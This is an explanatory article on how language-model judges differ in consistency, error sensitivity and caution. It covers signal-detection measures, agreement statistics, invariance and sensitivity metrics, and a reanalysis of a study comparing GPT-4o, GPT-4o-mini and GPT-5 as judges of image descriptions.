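# How language models used as judges differ in consistency, error sensitivity and caution, and how to choose one for an evaluation goal

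## What a language-model judge does and how judges can differ

A language-model judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, instructed to grade text, usually text that another language model wrote. People use these judges because chatbots produce open-ended answers that a program can't check against an answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer and often fail to detect whether the answer is coherent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that GPT-4's preferences matched human ones in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans matched each other.

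A judge's output depends on its prompt, scoring scale and settings as well as its model, so the same model with a new prompt is, for practical purposes, a new judge. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges voted on the same assertions, but one passed 63.5% of the assertions, another 53.6% and the third 41.7%.

### What goes in and what comes out

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes a judge as a function that takes the item to grade, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge can return a result, an explanation of that result and suggestions for improvement. The result is a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two answers. A reference answer helps most on factual questions where the judge's knowledge is unreliable.

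In single-answer scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. This method is simple and cheap to run, but Zheng and colleagues noted that absolute scores may miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

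In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie, so it doesn't need an absolute scale. This works well for subtle differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Pairwise results can also conflict with single-answer scores. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. Often there is no second answer to compare. For that reason, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, concentrates on "autograders", judges that score single answers against a rubric.

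A rubric is a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set attached to a given prompt, where each criterion names something to assess, such as correctness or safety, and may describe levels of performance. The judge gives one overall score under a holistic rubric, while under an analytic rubric it gives a separate verdict on each item, and these are combined into a total. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, sends each item to the judge in its own call to limit halo, in which the judge's overall impression affects scores it should give separately. Items may be yes-or-no questions, ordered scales or unordered categories. Grading an item with several score levels resembles a multiple-choice test, as Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*,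 and an option's position in the list can affect whether the judge picks it.

### Where people use judges

The oldest use of language-model judges is in benchmarks, where a judge grades models' answers to a fixed set of questions to rank the models.

Judges also provide rewards for training models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that earned more. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 rubric items for each medical or scientific prompt and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge then grades answers against the rubric, and the grades are used directly as the reward. If the judge overlooks an error, the reward isn't reduced, so training doesn't discourage the error.

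The third use is the production check, where a judge reads an answer before or after it reaches a user. If a failing verdict blocks the answer or the release of a new version, the judge is part of a gate. Few teams use a judge as the only gate. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 52% of surveyed teams use model judges and 74% rely on human checks. In its case studies, every team with a judge also used human review, and some sent low-confidence answers to experts and sampled the confident ones at random.

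### One answer, three judges

Suppose a user asks who reached the South Pole first, and when. The answer under review is invented, and short:

> Roald Amundsen's Norwegian expedition reached the South Pole first, on 14 December 1912. Robert Falcon Scott's party arrived about five weeks later.

The year is wrong because Amundsen arrived in 1911, but everything else is correct. The rubric has three items, and the first has twice the weight of each of the others. With yes-or-no items and positive weights, the formula in *Autorubric* simplifies to the weight of the items passed divided by the total weight.

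| Rubric item (weight) | Right verdict | Judge A, first run | Judge A, second run | Judge B, every run | Judge C, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every name and date is correct (2) | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| The answer names the leader of the first expedition (1) | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| The answer has at most two sentences (1) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
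| Weighted score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Judge A catches the wrong year on one run and misses it on the next, with the same answer, rubric and prompt. It lacks **consistency**, which is how often a judge returns the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. The simplest way to test consistency is to run the judge again on the same input. Another is to swap the order of two answers in a pairwise comparison, since order should not affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues use "consistency" in this second sense.

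Judge B is perfectly consistent but wrong every time. The fluent prose may have influenced its verdict, or it may have lacked the information to check the date. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) draws on measurement theory, in which random error makes a measurement unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid. Repeating the run reveals only random error. This mistake concerns **error sensitivity**, the share of faulty answers that a judge flags. Estimating that share takes many faulty answers, so one missed date proves little about it.

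Judge C detects the wrong year. It also fails the second item because the answer mentions "Amundsen's expedition" without calling him its leader. It still fails that item when the year is corrected to 1911, which makes the answer sound. This illustrates **caution**, which is how readily a judge fails an answer when the case is unclear. A cautious judge makes fewer misses and more false alarms (sound answers that it flags as faulty). For scores, the related term is severity, which is how far a judge's scores fall below a reference. On this answer, Judge C is severe by 0.25 and Judge B is lenient by 0.50.

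Caution can look like error sensitivity. A judge that failed every answer would catch every error. If a study counted only the overall verdict, a judge would also get credit for failing the South Pole answer over the word "leader" without noticing the error in the year. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, guard against both problems. They test whether judges notice that an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. They match each faulty answer with correct ones, including the same citation at a date when the old standard was still in force. They count a catch only if the judge names the cited document and says the answer is faulty because that document has been replaced.

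### Caution is not abstention

Some judges may decline to decide by answering "tie", "unsure" or "cannot assess". Researchers sometimes call this conservative too, which can be confusing. Zheng and colleagues use "conservative" for the rule of running a pairwise judge in both orders and declaring a win only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise. This rule withholds a preference when the two results differ, but it doesn't make the judge more likely to fail an answer.

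Definitions of abstention vary. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reserves "stable abstention" for a judge that returns "Equal" in both presentation orders. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) counts any tie or "No Selection" as abstention. Its baseline judge must pick a side, so it never abstains. A low abstention rate may therefore reflect only the options the judge was given. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends instructing the judge to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information it needs.

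When a judge abstains, the effect on the score depends on a rule outside the model. Rao and Callison-Burch offer four options: skip the item, score it zero, give partial credit, or count it as a failure. For example, Judge D might answer "cannot assess" on the South Pole dates and pass the other two items. Those same verdicts give the faulty answer 2/2 = 1.00 if the abstained item is skipped, the same score as from Judge B, and 2/4 = 0.50, the right result, if it is scored zero.

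Abstaining has a price as well, because someone must then look at the answer or do without a verdict. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) writes the expected loss of a pairwise judge as

L = P(wrong) + c · P(abstain),

where c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of an abstention relative to a wrong choice. Suppose one judge is wrong on 10% of cases and abstains on 20%, while another is wrong on 18% and always decides. Their losses are equal at c = 0.4. Below that the abstaining judge is the better choice, and above it the worse.

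### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

When it is known which answers are faulty, either because experts checked them or because a researcher planted the errors, each of a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts falls into one of four cells. The invented counts below cover 100 answers, 20 of them faulty.

| | Answer is faulty | Answer is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge fails it** | hit: 15 | false alarm: 10 |
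| **Judge passes it** | miss: 5 | correct pass: 70 |

Error sensitivity is hits divided by all faulty answers, 15/20 or 75%. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all sound answers, 10/80 or 12.5%. Making this judge more cautious would move answers from the bottom row to the top in both columns. Its discrimination is how well it distinguishes faulty answers from sound ones, regardless of where it sets its threshold for passing.

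Papers differ on which verdict they call "positive", so the same term can refer to opposite errors. In medical testing, "positive" means that the test found what it was looking for, so by analogy a judge that looks for faults would treat a faulty answer as the positive case. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, does this, and its "false negatives" are violations that the judge missed. Many other papers treat a pass as the positive case, which reverses every label. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a false negative is correct code that the judge rejected. In *SLMJury* (2026), a false positive is a wrong solution that the judge accepted. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a judge passes a correct answer, so its "specificity" corresponds to error sensitivity.

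| What the paper counts as positive | "False negative" | "False positive" | "Sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty answer (*UDHRBench*) | miss | false alarm | error sensitivity |
| A passing answer (*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, *SLMJury*, Lee and colleagues) | false alarm | miss | share of sound answers that the judge passes |

Mistaking which class is positive makes a strict judge look careless. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports 10.8% false negatives and 0.9% false positives as shares of all answers. Pass is the positive class, so the judge failed 15% of the answers that humans accepted and passed only about 3% of those that humans rejected.

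### Agreement beyond chance

Many studies condense such a table into one number, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share two raters would reach if each assigned fails and passes at random at their own usual rates. In the invented table, the judge agrees with the truth on 15 + 70 = 85 answers, so p_o = 0.85. The judge fails 25% of answers and 20% are faulty, so p_e = 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed all 100 answers would agree with the truth 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

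The same raw agreement can give different kappas. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who read 20 fetal heart traces and also agree on 85% of them. One called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is 0.52 and kappa is 0.69.

What kappa measures also depends on who the two raters are. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish studies in which one observer assesses the same cases repeatedly from studies in which different observers assess them once. Kappa between two runs of one judge measures its consistency, while kappa between a judge and an expert measures how closely the judge reproduces the expert's verdicts. Kappa between two judges doesn't show which, if either, is right.

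### Which study answers which question

Judge B would get a perfect score in a repeat-run study, and a judge that fails every answer would get a perfect score in a planted-error study that included no sound answers. Researchers have used several study designs, each best suited to one question.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison | Give several judges the same answers, with no key | Which judge fails more answers than the rest? |
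| Repeated runs | Give one judge the same answer again | Does the verdict hold? |
| Planted errors | Insert known faults into sound answers | Does the judge notice them? |
| Expert labels | Compare verdicts with those of specialists | How often does the judge depart from experts, and in which direction? |
| Examiner models | Apply the statistics that testing bodies use for human examiners | How severe is the judge, allowing for the quality of the answers it graded? |
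| Item-by-item analysis | Break results down by rubric item | On which criteria does the judge go wrong? |
| Set-up experiments | Vary the prompt, the scale or the number of judges | How much of the behaviour comes from the set-up and not from the model? |

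## Why one quality score cannot rank judges

Accuracy depends on both a judge's discrimination and its caution. Signal detection theory separates the two by using the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together.

### Discrimination and threshold as two numbers

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty answers give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two groups overlap. The judge fails every answer whose evidence exceeds its threshold. In the simplest version, both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the curves, in units of that spread, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres is c. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

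d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2. A judge that flags faulty and sound answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

When c is 0, the threshold lies midway between the two centres. A higher c means the judge needs more evidence before it fails an answer, so a cautious judge has a low or negative c. Dong and colleagues call a positive c "conservative", meaning reluctant to act. If the act is failing an answer, a "conservative" judge is therefore less cautious.

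### Three judges, three winners

Consider three invented judges, E, F and G, that grade the same 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty.

| | Judge E | Judge F | Judge G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged (of 100) | 60 (60%) | 75 (75%) | 90 (90%) |
| Sound answers flagged (of 900) | 18 (2%) | 45 (5%) | 108 (12%) |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 93.0% | 88.2% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
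| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| d′ | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.46 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.49 | −0.05 |

F1 is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), so it ignores correct passes. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty answers flagged and the share of sound answers passed.

E has the highest accuracy, F has a slightly higher F1 than the others, and G has the highest balanced accuracy. G's accuracy is even lower than the 90% a judge would score on this set by passing every answer. If half of the answers were faulty, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give E, F and G accuracies of 79%, 85% and 89%, reversing their order.

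For Judge E, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.02) is −2.054, which gives a d′ of 2.307 and a c of 0.900. The three judges have nearly the same d′, and with only 100 faulty answers, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.15. Their thresholds differ far more. If Judge E kept its d′ but used G's threshold, the formulas predict that it would flag about 89% of faulty answers and 14% of sound ones, close to G's own rates. A team that wants G's error rates may therefore be able to get them by moving E's threshold, without changing the model.

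When a judge returns a score, choosing a different pass mark moves the threshold. Rewording the rubric can also move it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety rubric with a more lenient one. Four judges changed their verdicts on 32% to 70.5% of items, and over 99% of those changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". This pattern is consistent with a moved threshold, but the direction of the changes can't show whether discrimination stayed the same. Dong and colleagues measured both threshold and discrimination in models deciding whether to use a tool. They nudged each model's internal activity towards acting, then trained the model to imitate its nudged copy. The threshold moved in all four models they trained this way, with no significant change in discrimination.

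### Similar accuracy, opposite mistakes

Real judges also differ in threshold more than their accuracy suggests. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) combined ten models, three prompts and two reasoning settings into 60 judges, which checked answers to 600 very hard questions. All 60 had accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%. On the 124 items where the judges were nearly unanimous, GPT-5.5's errors were all false alarms and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all misses. The accuracy figures are probably too high, because the answer key came largely from the judges' own majority verdicts.

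Accuracy can also change while discrimination seems to hold steady. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five judges reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. Averaged over the judges, a detailed account lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations either way, but their false-alarm rate, the share of good recommendations they wrongly flagged, rose from 39% to 60%. The value of c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Someone who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the judges had become worse at spotting errors.

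The d′ values in that study are less certain than the false-alarm rates. When the hit rate is 100%, its z-score is infinite, so researchers substitute a finite value that depends on how many cases they tested.

### Where a new threshold isn't enough

Adjusting a judge's threshold for flagging errors can't make it better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from clinical notes and asked judges to check the notes against transcripts. A judge that checked only whether the transcript supported the note flagged 9.6% of the notes with missing facts and 8.9% of the complete ones. When it was also asked whether anything important was missing, those figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. But d′, which measures how well the judge distinguished the two kinds of note, rose only from about 0.04 to 0.23, so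 the added question mostly made the judge more willing to flag notes, whether or not they were complete.

The prediction that Judge E can match Judge G also assumes that the two bell curves have equal spreads. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small models answering trivia questions. If spreads are equal, a plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) has a slope of 1, but the measured slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84. Those models were not judges, so these slopes may not apply to judges. Suppose a team moves Judge E's threshold until E flags 12% of sound answers, as G does. E would then flag about 87% of faulty answers if the spreads were equal, but only 78% if the slope were 0.6, which would make switching to G worthwhile. A team should therefore measure both rates again after moving a threshold.

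The value of c also depends on the answers in the test, because its zero point lies midway between the faulty and the sound ones. If the faults were one standard deviation more obvious, Judge E would flag 89% of them and still flag 2% of sound answers. Its c would drop from 0.90 to 0.40 even though its threshold had not changed. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against comparing c across benchmarks.

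Replacing a judge with a newer version can change more than the threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes three changes: the whole scale shifts, the judge ranks answers differently, or it becomes unable to tell them apart. The paper recommends recalibration only if the scale alone has shifted.

### When one score is enough

A single score can still rank judges for one fixed purpose. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider teams that use a judge to compare how often different models produce faulty answers. If a model's true fault rate is x, the judge flags this share of its answers:

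y = (hit rate) · x + (false-alarm rate) · (1 − x)

The gap between two models' flagged shares equals the gap between their true fault rates multiplied by Youden's J, which is the judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. For models with true fault rates of 10% and 15%, a gap of 5 percentage points, Judge E would show a gap of 2.9 points and Judge G a gap of 3.9.

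Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Balanced accuracy was the best of the common scores, but it still led to the wrong judge in a quarter of cases. Sampling noise is one likely reason. Judge G flags more answers than Judge E, so its counts vary more from sample to sample. With 1,000 answers from each model, the gap in the example is about 2.2 standard errors under Judge E and 2.1 under Judge G, so the extra noise cancels G's advantage in J. The formula also assumes that the judge has the same hit and false-alarm rates for every model it grades.

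Balanced accuracy is less useful for other purposes. It gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, even when one kind of error is more harmful. It also measures a judge only at its current threshold, so it ranks G above E even if a new threshold would make them nearly equal. And models with similar scores can behave in opposite ways. Dong and colleagues found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, one of which rarely called a tool while the other called it on most examples.

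### Invariance and sensitivity

Hit and false-alarm rates describe verdicts on a set of answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead defines two measures of how a judge responds when someone edits the text. Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the right verdict unchanged. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the right verdict.

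The judges assess whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. If a study tested a method in one river basin, extending the claim to all basins should change the verdict, but reordering the clauses should not. The criterion determines which edits should change the verdict. For example, more formal wording should affect a verdict on tone but not one on overclaiming.

R differs from error sensitivity. A judge that gives both the careful claim and the inflated one a failing verdict has flagged the faulty text, but the pair counts against its R because the verdict did not change.

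Chen and colleagues prove that S and R are logically independent, meaning that for any values s and r between 0 and 1, there is a judge with S = s and R = r. Their proof constructs a judge that repeats its original verdict with probability s after an edit that shouldn't matter, and switches with probability r after an edit that should. Because these rules cover separate cases, either probability can change without affecting the other, so a judge's stability under rewording doesn't limit its R.

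The clearest example is a constant judge, which passes everything. Its verdict never changes, so it scores S = 1 and R = 0 even if it never reads the text. A judge that switches its verdict after every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1, so R means little unless S is reported with it.

A judge that returns graded scores also has a different S and R at each pass mark, so its default setting gives only one point on a curve. Chen and colleagues prove that comparing judges at their defaults can favour the worse one. In their example, with illustrative numbers filled in, the weaker judge switches its verdict equally often whether or not an edit matters, so its S and R always add up to 1, while the stronger judge's add up to 1.05.

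| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Default pass marks | S = 0.10, R = 0.90 | S = 0.95, R = 0.10 |
| Both set to S = 0.95 | R = 0.05 | R = 0.10 |
| Both set to S = 0.15 | R = 0.85 | R = 0.90 |

At the default settings, the weaker judge appears far more sensitive (0.90 versus 0.10), but at any matched value of S, the stronger judge has the higher R. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues ask each one for a graded score and set the pass marks themselves. Coarse scoring limits how closely they can match S, because each of their seven judges had only two to nine usable pass marks.

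### How far the proofs reach

Calculating S and R requires knowing which edits change the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues had three human annotators label 478 pairs of sentences to decide this. A majority confirmed the intended effect for 246 of the 288 edits meant to matter, but only 96 of the 190 edits meant not to matter were kept. The annotators disagreed too often about two kinds of edit that lengthen a sentence, partly because one annotator thought that naming something more precisely changes the claim. The researchers dropped both kinds, so their S does not cover padding or elaboration, even though length is among the best-known influences on judges.

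R also does not measure the direction of a change. A pass-or-fail judge that always gave the opposite of the correct verdict would have S = 1 and R = 1, the same as a perfect judge. S and R therefore can't replace a check against verdicts known to be correct.

The judge in the independence proof has access to its verdict on the original text and the kind of edit that followed, whereas a real judge has access only to the text it is judging. This difference matters when edits form a chain. Suppose one edit turns a sound claim into an overclaim, and another makes it sound again in new words. A pass-or-fail judge that changes its verdict at both steps must return to its original one, so perfect sensitivity at each step forces invariance between the first and last versions. The proof holds for the design used by Chen and colleagues because they edit only original sentences, which avoids such chains.

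They also claim that no single number that rises with S and R can separate valid judges from degenerate ones, but their proof supports a narrower claim. The plain average of S and R is 0.5 for both the constant judge and the always-switching judge, so a minimum average below 0.5 admits both and one above 0.5 excludes both. The main problem with an average is that it hides how a judge fails. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 has the same average as one with S = R = 0.65, but the first misses most changes that matter, while the second reacts to about a third of those that don't.

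Nor does independence in principle show that S and R are unrelated in real judges. Logic allows any combination of height and weight, yet tall people tend to be heavier. A model that understands a text better may gain on both S and R, while a new pass mark may raise one and lower the other. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take independence to predict that majority voting over repeated runs will raise S without moving R. That doesn't follow, as two invented judges show. One fails overclaims on 80% of runs and sound claims on 20%, while the other fails both on 20% of runs. If runs are independent, a majority of three has these effects:

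| | S, one run | S, three votes | R, one run | R, three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that usually notices the change | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Judge that doesn't notice it | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Voting makes each judge's usual verdict more frequent, which raises R for judges that usually notice the change and lowers it for judges that usually miss it.

Some evidence suggests that judges can have one of these properties without the other. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tested whether pairwise judges invent a preference between identical answers and whether they choose the right answer when there is a real difference. In further configurations, judges passed the test with real differences but did not meet the standard for identical answers. Among the seven judges that Chen and colleagues measured, R ranged from 0.09 to 0.56 while S stayed above 0.90. High stability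 therefore doesn't determine R, but seven judges with such similar values of S are not enough to show how the two usually vary together.

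## Comparing judges on the same answers without knowing the right verdict

The easiest way to compare judges is to give them the same answers and see how their verdicts differ, because nobody has to establish which answers are faulty. But the differences alone don't show whether a judge that fails more answers is detecting more errors or is only more cautious.

### Three judges and 762 image descriptions

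*Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh, 2025) used this design to argue that three OpenAI models have distinct "evaluation personalities". It describes GPT-4o-mini as consistent, GPT-4o as good at detecting errors, and GPT-5 as extremely conservative. The data support only the GPT-5 label, and how conservative GPT-5 appears depends heavily on how the judges scored.

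The judges graded descriptions of 762 photographs, all written by a small NVIDIA model. People had already described the same photographs, and each judge compared the model's text with the human one. It gave three marks between 0 and 1: accuracy (A), completeness (C) and a penalty (P) for hallucination, meaning details that the human text doesn't support. A formula turned these marks into an overall score, with any result below 0 counting as 0:

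overall score = 0.6 · A + 0.4 · C − 1.0 · P

Each judge also wrote its own questions from the human text and used them to grade the description. On positive questions, the description earned 1 point for including a correct detail, 0 for leaving it out and −0.5 for getting it wrong. On negative questions, which covered specific mistakes, it earned 1 point for avoiding the mistake and −1 for making it. The question score is the average of the positive and negative results, with any result below 0 counted as 0. The combined score is 60% question score and 40% overall score.

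| Average, in % (± standard deviation) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.82 ± 6.29 | 85.01 ± 0.18 | 61.08 ± 15.27 |
| Completeness | 69.96 ± 5.45 | 70.01 ± 0.36 | 64.48 ± 15.35 |
| Hallucination penalty | 18.55 ± 6.43 | 14.99 ± 0.18 | 54.10 ± 18.84 |
| **Overall score** | 58.56 ± 11.40 | 64.02 ± 0.43 | 17.82 ± 19.98 |
| Question score | 67.10 ± 12.70 | 68.79 ± 11.99 | 59.00 ± 13.23 |
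| Combined score | 63.68 ± 9.74 | 66.88 ± 7.19 | 42.53 ± 12.91 |

GPT-5's overall score is 46 points below GPT-4o-mini's, and most of that gap comes from the penalty. Putting the average marks into the formula gives 64.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 8.3 for GPT-5. The penalty accounts for 39.1 of the 55.7 points between them. GPT-5's reported average is higher than 8.3 because many of its scores would have been negative and were counted as 0.

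The wording of the rubric may explain part of this. Under the rubric, the judge must penalise details "not mentioned in human descriptions", even if they are true of the photograph. The human texts are short and the model's are long, so a judge that follows the instruction literally will find many details to penalise. A detail that contradicts the human text can also lose points twice, once under accuracy and once under the penalty. GPT-5 could be cautious in general, or it could be applying this rubric as written.

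### A small spread is not consistency

The figures after the ± sign show how much each judge's scores varied across 762 different descriptions. Each judge graded each description only once, so the study didn't test whether a judge would repeat its verdict, although Abdoli and colleagues took GPT-4o-mini's ±0.43 as a sign of extraordinary consistency. If some descriptions are better than others, a judge that tracks quality should give them different scores, whereas a judge that gave every description the same score would have a spread of 0.

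One photograph, taken from a high angle, shows two footprints in desert sand with a stone half buried between them. The NVIDIA model described it as a beach seen from a low angle, with footprints in a circle around a piece of driftwood. Elsewhere, it called the stone a shell.

| Footprints description | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
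| Penalty for hallucination | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| **Overall score** | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Question score | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Judge's average question score, all images | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o-mini gave this badly wrong description the three marks it usually gives, for an overall score of 0.64. It gave the same marks to a description of three birds on a railing, although that description was much better by its own question score (0.70 against 0.25).

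GPT-4o-mini noticed some of the mistakes, but its overall score didn't reflect them. Its written comment mentions the circle and the driftwood but calls the result a "slight inaccuracy". When it worked through specific questions, it scored the footprints description far below its average, as the other two judges did.

The same thing seems to have happened across the whole set. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's overall scores and its question scores is effectively zero (−0.014), compared with 0.231 for GPT-4o and 0.314 for GPT-5. Abdoli and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks. A simpler explanation is that it gives a default set of marks when asked for an overall impression. GPT-5, which they describe as unstable, gave the overall scores that best matched its own question scores. Its spread of ±19.98 could come from real differences between descriptions,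 random variation between runs, or both, so the better match doesn't show that GPT-5 is consistent.

### "Negative detection" is not a hit rate

GPT-4o's reputation for detecting errors comes from a measure called "negative detection", on which it scored 92.21%, GPT-4o-mini 92.12% and GPT-5 79.17%. The measure is the average result on the negative questions, although its name suggests the share of errors that a judge catches. It rises when the judge decides that the description *avoided* a mistake, so a judge that overlooked every error would score 100%. If we ignore the rule that raises negative results to 0, these scores mean that GPT-4o found about 4% of the mistakes it asked about and GPT-5 found about 10%.

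The description of the three birds shows how misleading the label is. The birds were long-tailed tits, but the description repeatedly called them sparrows. GPT-4o wrote a question asking whether the description had mistaken the birds for sparrows or another species, then gave it the point for avoiding that mistake. GPT-4o-mini did the same, while GPT-5 caught the error. But GPT-5 also credited the description with naming long-tailed tits, perhaps because that name appeared in the labels above the passages about sparrows. All three judges mentioned the sparrows in their comments on the overall score, so GPT-4o caught the error in one format but missed it in another.

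Abdoli and colleagues also report that the judges have a two-to-one bias towards criticism, since their results on negative questions are about twice those on positive questions. This ratio mostly reflects the scoring rules. A blank description would contain no correct details and no mistakes, so it would score 0 on the positive questions and 1 on the negative ones, for a question score of 0.5. GPT-5's average for the real descriptions was only 0.59.

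### One set of questions for all three judges

Judges that write their own questions are partly grading against different rubrics. GPT-4o wrote 10 questions for the footprints, and the other two judges wrote 20 each. Abdoli and colleagues therefore had a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write one set of questions per photograph, and all three judges answered those questions.

| Gemini's questions, in % (± standard deviation) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
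|---|---|---|---|
| Positive questions | 48.08 ± 23.85 | 59.59 ± 22.16 | 40.67 ± 24.77 |
| Negative questions | 90.89 ± 16.35 | 86.04 ± 18.06 | 88.97 ± 20.03 |
| Question score | 69.48 ± 16.06 | 72.82 ± 16.21 | 64.82 ± 17.24 |

The order of strictness stayed the same, with GPT-5 the strictest and GPT-4o-mini the most lenient, but the gap between them was only 8 points, against 46 in the overall scores. All three judges had similar spreads, as they had on their own questions, so GPT-4o-mini's tiny spread appeared only in its overall scores. The experiment with Gemini's questions didn't repeat the overall scoring, so it can't confirm Abdoli and colleagues' conclusion that the tiny spread is inherent to the model.

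GPT-4o reported the fewest mistakes on the negative questions and GPT-4o-mini the most, the opposite of what you would expect from their labels. The only finding that holds across the overall scores, the judges' own questions and the shared questions is that GPT-5 is relatively strict.

### Changing the judge in newer benchmarks

Several recent benchmarks include a judge swap, in which a second or third judge grades saved answers. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 14 models follow multiple instructions given over a conversation. Part of the benchmark has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 rubric items each, and a response passes only if it meets every item. Programs check about a fifth of the items, and a judge checks the rest. As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 passed an average of 68.1% of the 14 models' responses, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B passed 64.3%, and GPT-5.5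 passed 61.2%.

The judges looked much closer on single items, where two judges agreed 92.7% to 94.5% of the time, depending on the pair. However, Cohen's kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64, because about 90% of those items passed under any judge.

When a task passes only if every item passes, small differences in strictness between judges become larger differences in task pass rates. Suppose one judge passes 95% of items and another passes 93.5%. With 6.8 independent items per task, they would pass about 71% and 63% of tasks, so a difference of 1.5 points would grow to about 7.

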